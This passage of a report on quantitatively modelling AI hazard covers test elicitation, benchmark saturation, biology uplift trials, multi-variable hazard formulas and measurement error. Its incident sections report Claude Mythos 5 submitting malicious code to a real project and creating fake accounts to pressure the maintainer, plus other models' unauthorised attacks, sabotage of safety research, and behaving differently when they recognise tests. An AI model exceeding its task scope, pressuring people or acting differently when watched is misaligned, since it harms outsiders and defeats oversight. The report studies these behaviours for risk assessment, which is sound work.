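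One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five security experts with different backgrounds. The model first analyses what an AI could do if it were able to solve a given puzzle. It then estimates a probability, and the researchers average the five answers.

The researchers checked the simulated experts in several ways. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzles and moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the victim's defences. Estimates for the same models based on two different security benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also tested a human reviewer of the no-AI estimates by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

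These checks mainly show that the estimates are consistent and that an expert can catch gross mistakes. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the checks don't show that the estimates are right. The researchers hope to publish predictions for experiments with human participants before the results are in, which would be a stronger check.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Nine human experts also worked through one scenario, and their probability estimates closely matched the simulated panel's. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts often expected AI to have much less effect than the human experts did. The simulated experts also expressed less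 uncertainty, especially at high levels of capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Other evidence also suggests that simulated experts agree with one another too much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares many models' answers to one question about AI risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent for the models and from 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. The researchers' median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. A hazard estimate that averages expert opinion depends heavily on that minority, which a simulated panel may not include.

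*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because they are cheap and fast enough to repeat as threats change. That is an advantage when a new model comes out every few months, but the panels' ranges are probably too narrow to use without adjustment.

### What weak elicitation hides

Everything so far assumes that the test result reflects what the model can do. In fact it reflects what the testers brought out of it. Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget they use for this purpose. If a model passes a test fairly, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to use it. Weak elicitation can therefore only make a model look less capable than it is. (Leaked test answers can make it look more capable, but that is a separate problem.)

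Results on Cybench show how large the shortfall can be. When its developers tested eight models in 2024, no model working without guidance solved a puzzle with a first solve time above 11 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute later used its own software tools to test five models, including several of the same ones. Murray and colleagues report that all five solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. Going from 11 to 32 minutes is about one and a half doublings, which would multiply the estimated hazard by 1.6 to 2.9 with the slopes of 0.29 and 0.68 above. The tools don't account for all of this difference, because the two tests differed in other ways too.

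Further training can also raise results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training an open model specifically in biology to try to find the upper limit of its ability. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On one, the model had at first mostly refused to answer, and after training it scored above human experts. The low initial score had reflected its unwillingness to help, which anyone who can download a model can train away. On another test, it remained below the experts even with extra training data, which is better evidence of a real limit than an ordinary failed test.

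A model may also underperform on purpose or recognise that it is being tested.

Chained risk models are especially vulnerable to these errors, because the same weak test can affect every step. If poor elicitation makes each of four probabilities 20 percent too low, their product is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of its true value. Murray and colleagues warn that weak elicitation would lower the estimated risk in all scenarios at once, and they expect this possibility to outweigh every other uncertainty once a risk model includes it. Averaging over more tests doesn't correct this error if testers run them all the same way.

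How much elicitation an analyst should assume depends on the hazard. For an attack by a skilled group, the relevant level of performance is close to the best anyone can get from the model. For ordinary users, it may be much lower. Performance also rises over time as people learn to use a model and build better tools around it, so the hazard can increase after release even if the model itself doesn't change.

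### Running out of tests

Dangerous-capability tests have been most useful for showing that a model can't do something. If a model fails tasks that are easier than a real attack, and the testers have tried hard to get it to succeed, the developer can argue that the model could not help much with an attack. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make this argument, and knows only that the model has the tested ability, not how far its ability extends beyond the test.

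Written tests in biology had largely reached this point by 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. On a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 45.1 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 44.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, against 38.4 percent for human experts. In a post for METR (2026), the researcher Luca Righetti argues that companies could once use such tests to help rule out risks because AI did worse than experts. Now that AI does better on most of them, he thinks the tests alone are no longer enough.

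Claude Opus 4.6 also reached the top of Anthropic's tests of whether AI could automate AI research, in early 2026. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher. The staff may well have been right, but outsiders can't repeat the survey, and a hazard model can't use it as a score.

Harder tests are possible but expensive. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and pays two specialists to complete each one so that the human times are reliable. The specialists would do 3,200 hours of skilled work, which would cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. The process also takes months, during which the models keep improving.

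METR gives estimated costs for two existing biology benchmarks: $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of o3's result, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, which helps justify the expense. But a benchmark meant mainly to show that AI is still worse than experts loses most of its value as soon as a model beats them, often within months.

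### A trial in a real laboratory

An alternative is to measure what people can do with the model's help. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest experiment of this kind so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

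Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on some parts of the work. For example, 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

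The measured effect of AI was much larger on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with or without AI models from the same period. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. An analyst who used this ratio unadjusted in a risk model would have multiplied the chance of success at a laboratory step by about four, well above the range from the trial.

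The difference arises partly because laboratory work requires manual skill and judgement that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Beginners may also fail to notice a model's errors, which were frequent in one of the core tasks. Users probably also failed to get the most out of the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the beginners using them.

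The null result is weaker evidence than it may appear. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17 percent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence" only that there was no large effect. In a hazard model, the right entry for this step is a multiplier of around 1.4 that could be as high as 2.6, rather than 1 with no uncertainty.

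The result also covers only beginners using models from mid-2025. It doesn't measure how much AI helps trained scientists, who can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The 2025 multiplier may not hold for newer models either. GPT-6 Astra is 19 ECI points above o3, one of the models in the trial. If hazard doubles every 10 points, as in the earlier examples, that gap makes the hazard nearly four times higher.

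Setting up the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, so a trial like this can't inform the decision to release a particular model. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good benchmark. Righetti proposes running one perhaps twice a year, with several models at once, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every release. For a hazard model, this would mean re-estimating the link between test scores and real success every six months. The approach makes sense as long as a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

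### Forecasts that depend on test results

Experts can also estimate directly how a test result changes the risk of catastrophe. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a hazard model with this test as a yes-or-no covariate, passing it would multiply the hazard by five.

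Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The same experts thought that safeguards could offset most of an increase in risk. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. They lowered this estimate to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

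In a second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial. The median predictions were that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, both far above the actual figures. Virologists overestimated the most, at 30 and 40 percent, and the general forecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. This is a reason to be cautious about any risk model whose probabilities come only from subject specialists.

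After learning the result, participants lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also estimated the risk under different hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the others succeeded, 1.3 percent if half of the trial participants succeeded, and 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did.

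These three medians lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a constant risk of about 0.19 percent plus about 0.022 percentage points for each percentage point of beginners' success. A constant risk is plausible because laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people would remain possible even if no beginner ever succeeded. But the log-linear formula, fitted to the first two points, would predict a risk of about 2 percent when half of participants succeed, instead of 1.3 percent. A constant plus a term that depends on the test is probably the better form for a hazard that has sources other than AI.

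Experts in the first survey said their estimate would rise to 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists, but the second survey, taken after o3 had done so, still had a median of 0.3 percent. The surveys are only roughly comparable, because they had different panels and defined the outbreak slightly differently. Still, a likely explanation is that people trust a test less once a model has passed it, much as the more cautious group in the Cybench study doubted that solving puzzles meant much for real attacks. In that case, the fivefold increase is too large to use as the slope.

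## The case for several measures, including some that are not about capability

A language model on a computer with no network connection can't attack anyone's servers, however well it does on hacking tests. The same model is more dangerous if its operator connects it to the internet, switches off the filters that block harmful requests, or runs ten thousand copies. Its tendencies, such as how reliably it stays within its instructions, also matter. Capability measures don't capture these differences. Adding more benchmarks won't help, because their scores vary mostly along one dimension and all describe what a model can do.

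Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose classifying AI systems on four axes: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field in which people use the system, and its purpose and safety record. They argue that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks depending on how independently they act. Their autonomy scale has five levels, ranging from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start further agents or change their own deployment.

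### A hazard with five variables

The log-linear formula extends easily to several variables:

H = n · h0 · exp(bx + cp + da − gs)

H is the total hazard from all copies of a system, and n is the number of copies in use. The other variables are capability (x), the tendency to misbehave (p), access to tools and networks (a) and the strength of safeguards (s). The minus sign is there because safeguards lower the hazard.

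Suppose open internet access multiplies the hazard by 5 and safeguards divide it by 10. A model with internet access and no safeguards is then 50 times as hazardous as the same model with safeguards and no access. If hazard doubles every 10 ECI points, a 50-fold difference equals about 56 points, which is more than the 37 points between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. The multipliers are invented, but even much smaller ones would matter as much as several years of capability progress.

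### How a missing variable hides the danger

Suppose each unit of capability doubles the hazard, and each unit of safeguards halves it. A developer strengthens its safeguards by one unit with every new generation:

| Generation | Capability | Safeguards | Monthly hazard | Monthly hazard with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
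| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

An analyst who records only capability and the actual hazard finds a slope of zero and concludes that capability is harmless. If somebody then steals the fourth model and removes its safeguards, the hazard is eight times what the analyst expects.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Here its size is easy to calculate:

fitted slope = b − g · δ

where δ is the number of units by which safeguards rise for each unit of capability. In the table, b and g are both 0.69 and δ is 1, so the fitted slope is 0. If safeguards rose only half as fast as capability, the fitted slope would be 0.35, and each unit of capability would seem to raise the hazard by 41 percent when it really doubles it. Leaving out access has the opposite effect if developers give stronger models more of it. If the extra access multiplies the hazard by 1.5 in each generation, capability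 appears to triple the hazard.

The biased slope predicts the next generation's hazard correctly only while safeguards keep pace with capability, and hazard estimates are most needed when safeguards fall behind.

Recording safeguards would not solve the problem in this example. Safeguards equal capability in every generation, so the analyst can't tell from the data whether both effects are large or both are zero. The analyst needs cases in which the same model ran with different safeguards.

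### Access and safeguards in the incidents of 2026

Some of these cases come from security tests, because testers often switch safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real computer systems during such tests, with the usual cyber safeguards off. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

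Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000. After a fourth came to light, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, a rate of less than 1 per 100 million. The first rate is more than 2,000 times the second, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts offered little or no opportunity for such an incident. An analyst who applied the second rate to an unguarded agent with open internet access would greatly underestimate the hazard. All four incidents involved both internet access and missing safeguards, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed to the danger.

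Different models also behaved differently under similar conditions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the tests allowed open internet access and that some safety filters were disabled. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of these in 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5 (21 percent), which leaves one in the other 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

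### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, both in simulations that could not affect anyone outside them.

In the first experiment, the researchers replayed the incident. They took the summary of progress that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

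Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it mostly answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause such harm. The gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended partly on how the question was worded, but it is a good reason not to measure a model's tendencies by asking it questions.

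The second experiment used 100 varied scenarios. In each, a model had to solve a security puzzle with a clearly stated target, after a series of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated project. When a model didn't try, they examined its written reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
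|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

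Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose with capability. It also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more memory. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. An analyst who used capability as the only covariate would estimate a steep positive slope from OpenAI's models and a negative one from the recent Claude models.

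A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as its attack rate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. Greater capability would therefore probably raise the hazard more for a model like GPT-5.5. The formula above can't represent this because it assumes that a unit of capability multiplies the hazard by the same amount whatever the model's tendencies. Letting the effect vary requires an interaction term, the product of capability and tendency, with its own slope.

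The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests.

If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test and otherwise attacked 60 percent of the time, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise the test in about 99.5 percent of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 0.3 percent. That seems too high for test recognition to explain the whole improvement, so at least some of it is probably real. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so nobody can rule the explanation out.

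The 32 percent figure for GPT-6 Astra may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting back were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still regard such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its victim simulated when the victim was real.

### Misbehaviour and capability in other studies

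Other recent results are also mixed. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. They also found that Claude Opus 4.5 Preview raised the possibility of a test less often than the older Sonnet 4.5, so awareness of testing doesn't grow with every release.

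In a later round, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began sabotage on its own, and both refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. A single score for tendency would hide that a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. In Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models that shared their later training, the larger models behaved better.

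With such mixed results, an analyst can't infer a model's tendencies from its capability, and has to measure them separately for each model.

### Years, flight hours or landings

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with machines. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) points out that an aircraft wears out with age, hours in the air and number of landings. Two aircraft of the same age can be in very different condition, so an engineer has to decide which measure of wear to use or how to combine them.

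*A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing* (Farewell and Cox, 1979) looks for a single time scale that would explain the pattern of failures simply. Its medical example has two time scales for each woman, her age and the time since the birth of her first child. *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (Duchesne, 1999) notes that Farewell and Cox gave a way to check a proposed scale but no general way to find one.

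In the 1990s Kordonsky and Gertsbakh defined the goal more exactly. On what they called a load-invariant scale, two machines with the same reading have used up the same share of their expected life, however differently their owners have treated them. Duchesne calls this an ideal time scale and writes it as

Pr(X ≥ x | usage history) = G(t)

Here X is the machine's age at failure, t is its reading on the combined scale at age x, and G is a survival curve shared by all machines. Once an engineer knows t, the rest of the usage history adds no information about survival. This closely resembles Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint.

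Kordonsky and Gertsbakh find a scale by combining the measures with a weight, for example t = years + η · cycles, and choosing the η for which the failure times vary least relative to their average. In an idealized example, four machines fail after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, having completed 80,000, 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 load cycles. The standard deviation is 45 percent of the average whether time is measured in years or in cycles. But if every 10,000 cycles count as one year, all four machines fail at exactly 10, so they would choose that weight.

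Duchesne proved that this method finds the right weight for a common class of scales, but saw no obvious reason why it should always work. His thesis also develops other methods, based on the idea that heavily and lightly used machines should fail at the same readings on average when the scale is right. These methods have the advantage that they can include machines that were still working when the study ended.

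### What carries over to a record without failures

None of these methods can find the weights if nothing has failed. Without failure times there is no spread to minimise, and a hazard of zero fits the record perfectly whatever the weights are.

We would learn little even from a few failures. For the simple model t = years^(1−η) · miles^η, Duchesne derives the variance of the estimated η as 1/(n·s²), where n is the number of failures and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of miles per year. If s is 0.58, as in one study of cars, the standard error of η is about 0.27 with 40 failures and 0.86 with four. An error of 0.86 is too large for the estimate to be useful, because η lies between 0 and 1.

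The formula also shows why usage has to vary. If every car covered the same distance each year, nobody could separate the wear caused by age from the wear caused by mileage. Similarly, if safeguards, access and scale of use all rise together with capability, a longer record of the same kind won't separate their effects. An analyst can check whether they do rise together before any catastrophe happens.

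The choice of scale matters even when no catastrophe has occurred. Suppose AI agents complete 10 million tasks in a year without one. By the 3/T rule, the upper limit is 0.25 catastrophes a month, or 3 per 10 million tasks. If use grows tenfold the next year, the monthly limit still allows 3 catastrophes that year, but the per-task limit allows 30. Counting by task is safer if each task is a new opportunity for harm, while counting by month is more reasonable if the danger comes from a single slow process, such as theft of the model.

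Engineers also speed up failures on purpose. If they know that a component's wear depends on voltage multiplied by time, they can test it briefly at high voltage and calculate its life in normal use. A security test of a model with open internet access and no filters similarly produces enough lesser incidents to estimate how each condition changes their rate. But nobody yet knows how to convert the attack rate in such a test into a rate for guarded models in ordinary use.

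One assumption of the engineering methods clearly fails for AI. Duchesne assumes that a machine's pattern of use doesn't depend on how close it is to failing, but AI developers and testers react to warning signs. AISI, for example, no longer allows internet access as standard in its security tests. A dangerous model may accumulate little exposure with wide access because people restrict it after the first incident.

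### The case for a single measure

The strongest reason for using only one measure is that there are few model generations. Suppose an analyst has one incident rate for each of eight generations. Estimating a baseline and a slope for capability uses up two of the eight numbers, which leaves six for checking the fit. Adding slopes for tendency, access and safeguards leaves three. If capability can also interact with each of these, three more slopes use up the rest, and the hazard model will fit any eight rates perfectly.

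Correlated measures make this worse. When two covariates share a proportion r² of their variation, the variance of each estimated slope grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). Ho and colleagues found that their benchmark index and METR's time horizons share 85 percent of their variation, so using both would make each slope's variance 6.7 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. An analyst who only wants to predict the hazard of similar systems would gain almost nothing by adding the second measure.

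More measures also allow an analyst to choose a convenient result. The five kinds of capability measure, together with tendency, access, safeguards and scale of use, make nine candidates and 511 possible combinations. Even if none of the nine were related to incidents, testing each one separately at the usual 5 percent level would give a 37 percent chance that at least one appeared to matter, assuming the tests are independent. A company that wanted to release a model could report the combination that gave the lowest estimated hazard. Committing to the measures in advance would prevent this, but it would also prevent analysts from adding a variable that turned out to be important.

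Finally, a law based on one number is easier to write and enforce. California can require reporting above 10^26 operations without deciding how to weight safeguards against capability. Toh and Jain avoid weights by placing each system in the highest tier that any of their four axes indicates, but this produces more false alarms. If each axis independently had a 10 percent chance of placing a system too high, 34 percent of systems would be placed in too strict a tier.

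These objections apply mainly to estimating every slope from the historical record, which an analyst doesn't have to do. Scale of use can enter the hazard model as exposure, with no slope to estimate. Experiments can measure the effects of access and safeguards by running the same model with each on and off. Testing eight models under all four combinations gives 32 conditions without waiting for a new generation of models. Using several measures also makes it easier to notice a new system with an unusual combination of values.

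Tendency is harder to handle this way because experimenters can't switch it on and off in a finished model. They have to compare different models instead, and the newest ones increasingly detect when they are being tested. Tendency is the strongest candidate to include alongside capability in a hazard model, but analysts can currently measure it less well than any other variable.

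## How measurement error distorts the estimated hazard

A hazard model should use each system's true capability, but an analyst has only a test score or a rough estimate, which may be too high or too low. The effect on the estimated hazard depends on how the error arises. Some errors lead the analyst to underestimate how much capability raises the hazard, some leave that estimate correct, and some favour one developer's models over another's.

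### Classical, Berkson and systematic error

Classical error is random scatter in the readings around the true value. If testers run a model on the same benchmark five times, its scores will differ slightly because its answers vary by chance. *Generalized measurement error* gives the condition for classical error as E(W | X) = X, meaning that the readings W of systems with true value X average X.

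With Berkson error, the true values scatter around a value the analyst has assigned. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* explains that this happens when researchers give everyone in a group the same value, usually the group's average. Studies of workplace hazards often do this. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* describes job exposure matrices, which assign one value to a whole group of workers when researchers lack accurate measurements of past exposure. An analyst who sorts AI models into classes by training compute and gives each model its class's average capability introduces the same kind of error. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would get the same value despite their different ECI scores.

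Systematic error pushes readings in one direction. Weak elicitation, for example, always makes a model look less capable. An equal shift in every reading changes only h0, as with time horizons. The error does more damage when it differs between groups, which in AI testing can be developers. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of demographic groups that report their exposure less accurately than others.

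### One model on two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by itself, and its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

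According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the official setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

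| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The higher figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't specify the setup. It can't be the standard setup, because the model scored 81.2 percent on that one. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and trails it on the adapted one.

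The size of the difference varies widely between developers. The ECI formula gives a rough idea of what it means in capability, if ARC-AGI-3 has the slope of 0.21 that Epoch AI estimated for the original ARC-AGI. Changing the setup then moves Gemini 4 Argon by about 17 index points and Fable 5.2 by about 11. If each point raises the log of the hazard by 0.1, the change multiplies the estimated hazard by nearly 6 for Gemini and by 3 for Fable. (A score of 100 percent corresponds to no finite capability, so the formula gives no figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.)

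ARC Prize intends the standard setup for comparing models under identical conditions and the adapted one for seeing how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A hazard model should use the score from the setup closest to how people run the system. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it also uses the adapted setup's two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the adapted score is probably the better one for those products. Reasoning effort also affects the score, mainly on the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. Its adapted scores stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level.

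Repeating the test on one setup would not reveal this error, because every run shares it.

### Why random error flattens the slope

Let X be a system's true capability, in points above the average, and let W = X + U be the reading, where U is classical error. Suppose X and U both follow normal distributions and are independent. The hazard is h0 · exp(bX), so h0 is the hazard of a system of exactly average capability. The share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between systems is

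r = var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

A high reading usually comes partly from high capability and partly from luck. On average, a system with reading W therefore has a true capability of only rW. Systems with the same reading still differ in true capability, with a variance of var(X)(1 − r). For a normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(bX) is exp(bm + b²v/2). Substituting the mean and variance gives

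average hazard at reading W = h0 · exp(rbW) · exp(b² var(X)(1 − r)/2)

The slope on the reading is rb, which is smaller than b whenever there is error. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that epidemiologists call this attenuation or regression dilution. The last factor is a constant that raises the hazard at every reading by the same proportion. It arises because the exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so systems that are more capable than expected from their reading add more hazard than the less capable ones subtract.

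Suppose true capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, and b is 0.1. Then r is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, the fitted slope is 0.08, and the constant is exp(0.1), or about 1.11. A system whose true capability is 40 points above average has a hazard e^4 times the baseline, or about 55 times. If its measured capability is also 40 points above average, the fitted model gives 1.11 × e^3.2, or about 27 times. At 10 points above average, the true multiple is 2.7 and the fitted one is 2.5, so an analyst would notice little discrepancy in the range where most of the data lie.

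Berkson error, by contrast, leaves the slope at b and raises the hazard by a constant factor. If the true values scatter around the assigned value W with variance v, the average hazard at W is h0 · exp(bW) · exp(b²v/2). With a standard deviation of 5 and b at 0.1, the last factor makes the hazard 13 percent higher at every W.

That holds only if true capability varies by the same amount within every compute class. Suppose its standard deviation is 5 points in one class and 15 in the next, perhaps because only some developers in the higher class use heavy reinforcement learning. The constant would then rise from 1.13 in the first class to 3.1 in the second, and the analyst would attribute the extra hazard to compute.

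A general index has Berkson error as a measure of one dangerous skill, because systems with the same score differ in that skill. In the earlier example, each standard deviation of skill multiplied the hazard by ten, and the part of the skill outside the index had a standard deviation of 0.45, so the average hazard at any score is 1.7 times that of a typical system with that score. The average is the right figure for estimating the total danger from many systems, but it overestimates the hazard of a typical system.

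### When the flatter slope gives the right answer

The slope of 0.08 is appropriate for predicting hazard from readings if the new system comes from the same population as the old ones. Among systems in that population with a reading of 40, the average true capability is 32 and the average hazard is 27 times the baseline, as the fitted model predicts. An analyst who applied the true slope of 0.1 to the raw reading would overestimate the hazard at 55 times the baseline.

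The prediction fails when the analyst knows that the system comes from a more capable generation. Suppose the new generation averages 40 points above the old one and has the same spread. A reading of 40 is then average for the system's generation, so there is no reason to think that luck inflated it. The expected true capability is 40, and the average hazard is e^4 times 1.11, or about 60 times the baseline, but the fitted model still predicts 27 times the baseline.

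Most applications to new AI systems are of this kind. In the old population, only about one system in 6,000 would have a reading of 40 or more. A developer that reports such a reading has almost certainly built a stronger generation of model, and other evidence, such as a larger training run, will usually confirm this.

Analysts can deal with this by letting the expected capability depend on the generation, but that leaves only the variation within generations to estimate the slope from. If true capability within a generation has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same as the error, r is 0.5 and the slope on the reading is 0.05. Adding release date as a covariate also shrinks the slope, because the model then estimates it mainly from systems of similar age. The date absorbs part of the effect of capability, so capability looks less dangerous even though the data haven't changed.

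Prentice's condition for surrogates suggests checking whether systems with equal readings still differ in their rate of incidents. Noise also complicates this check, because it can create a difference even when capability explains all of the hazard. Suppose two generations of systems have average capabilities of 0 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. If an old system and a new one both have a reading of 10, the old one probably scored above its true capability and the new one below. Their expected capabilities are 8 and 12, so with b at 0.1, the new system has a 49 percent higher expected hazard. An analyst might wrongly conclude that newer systems are more dangerous for some reason other than capability. Comparing systems with equal expected capability, instead of equal readings, removes the false difference.

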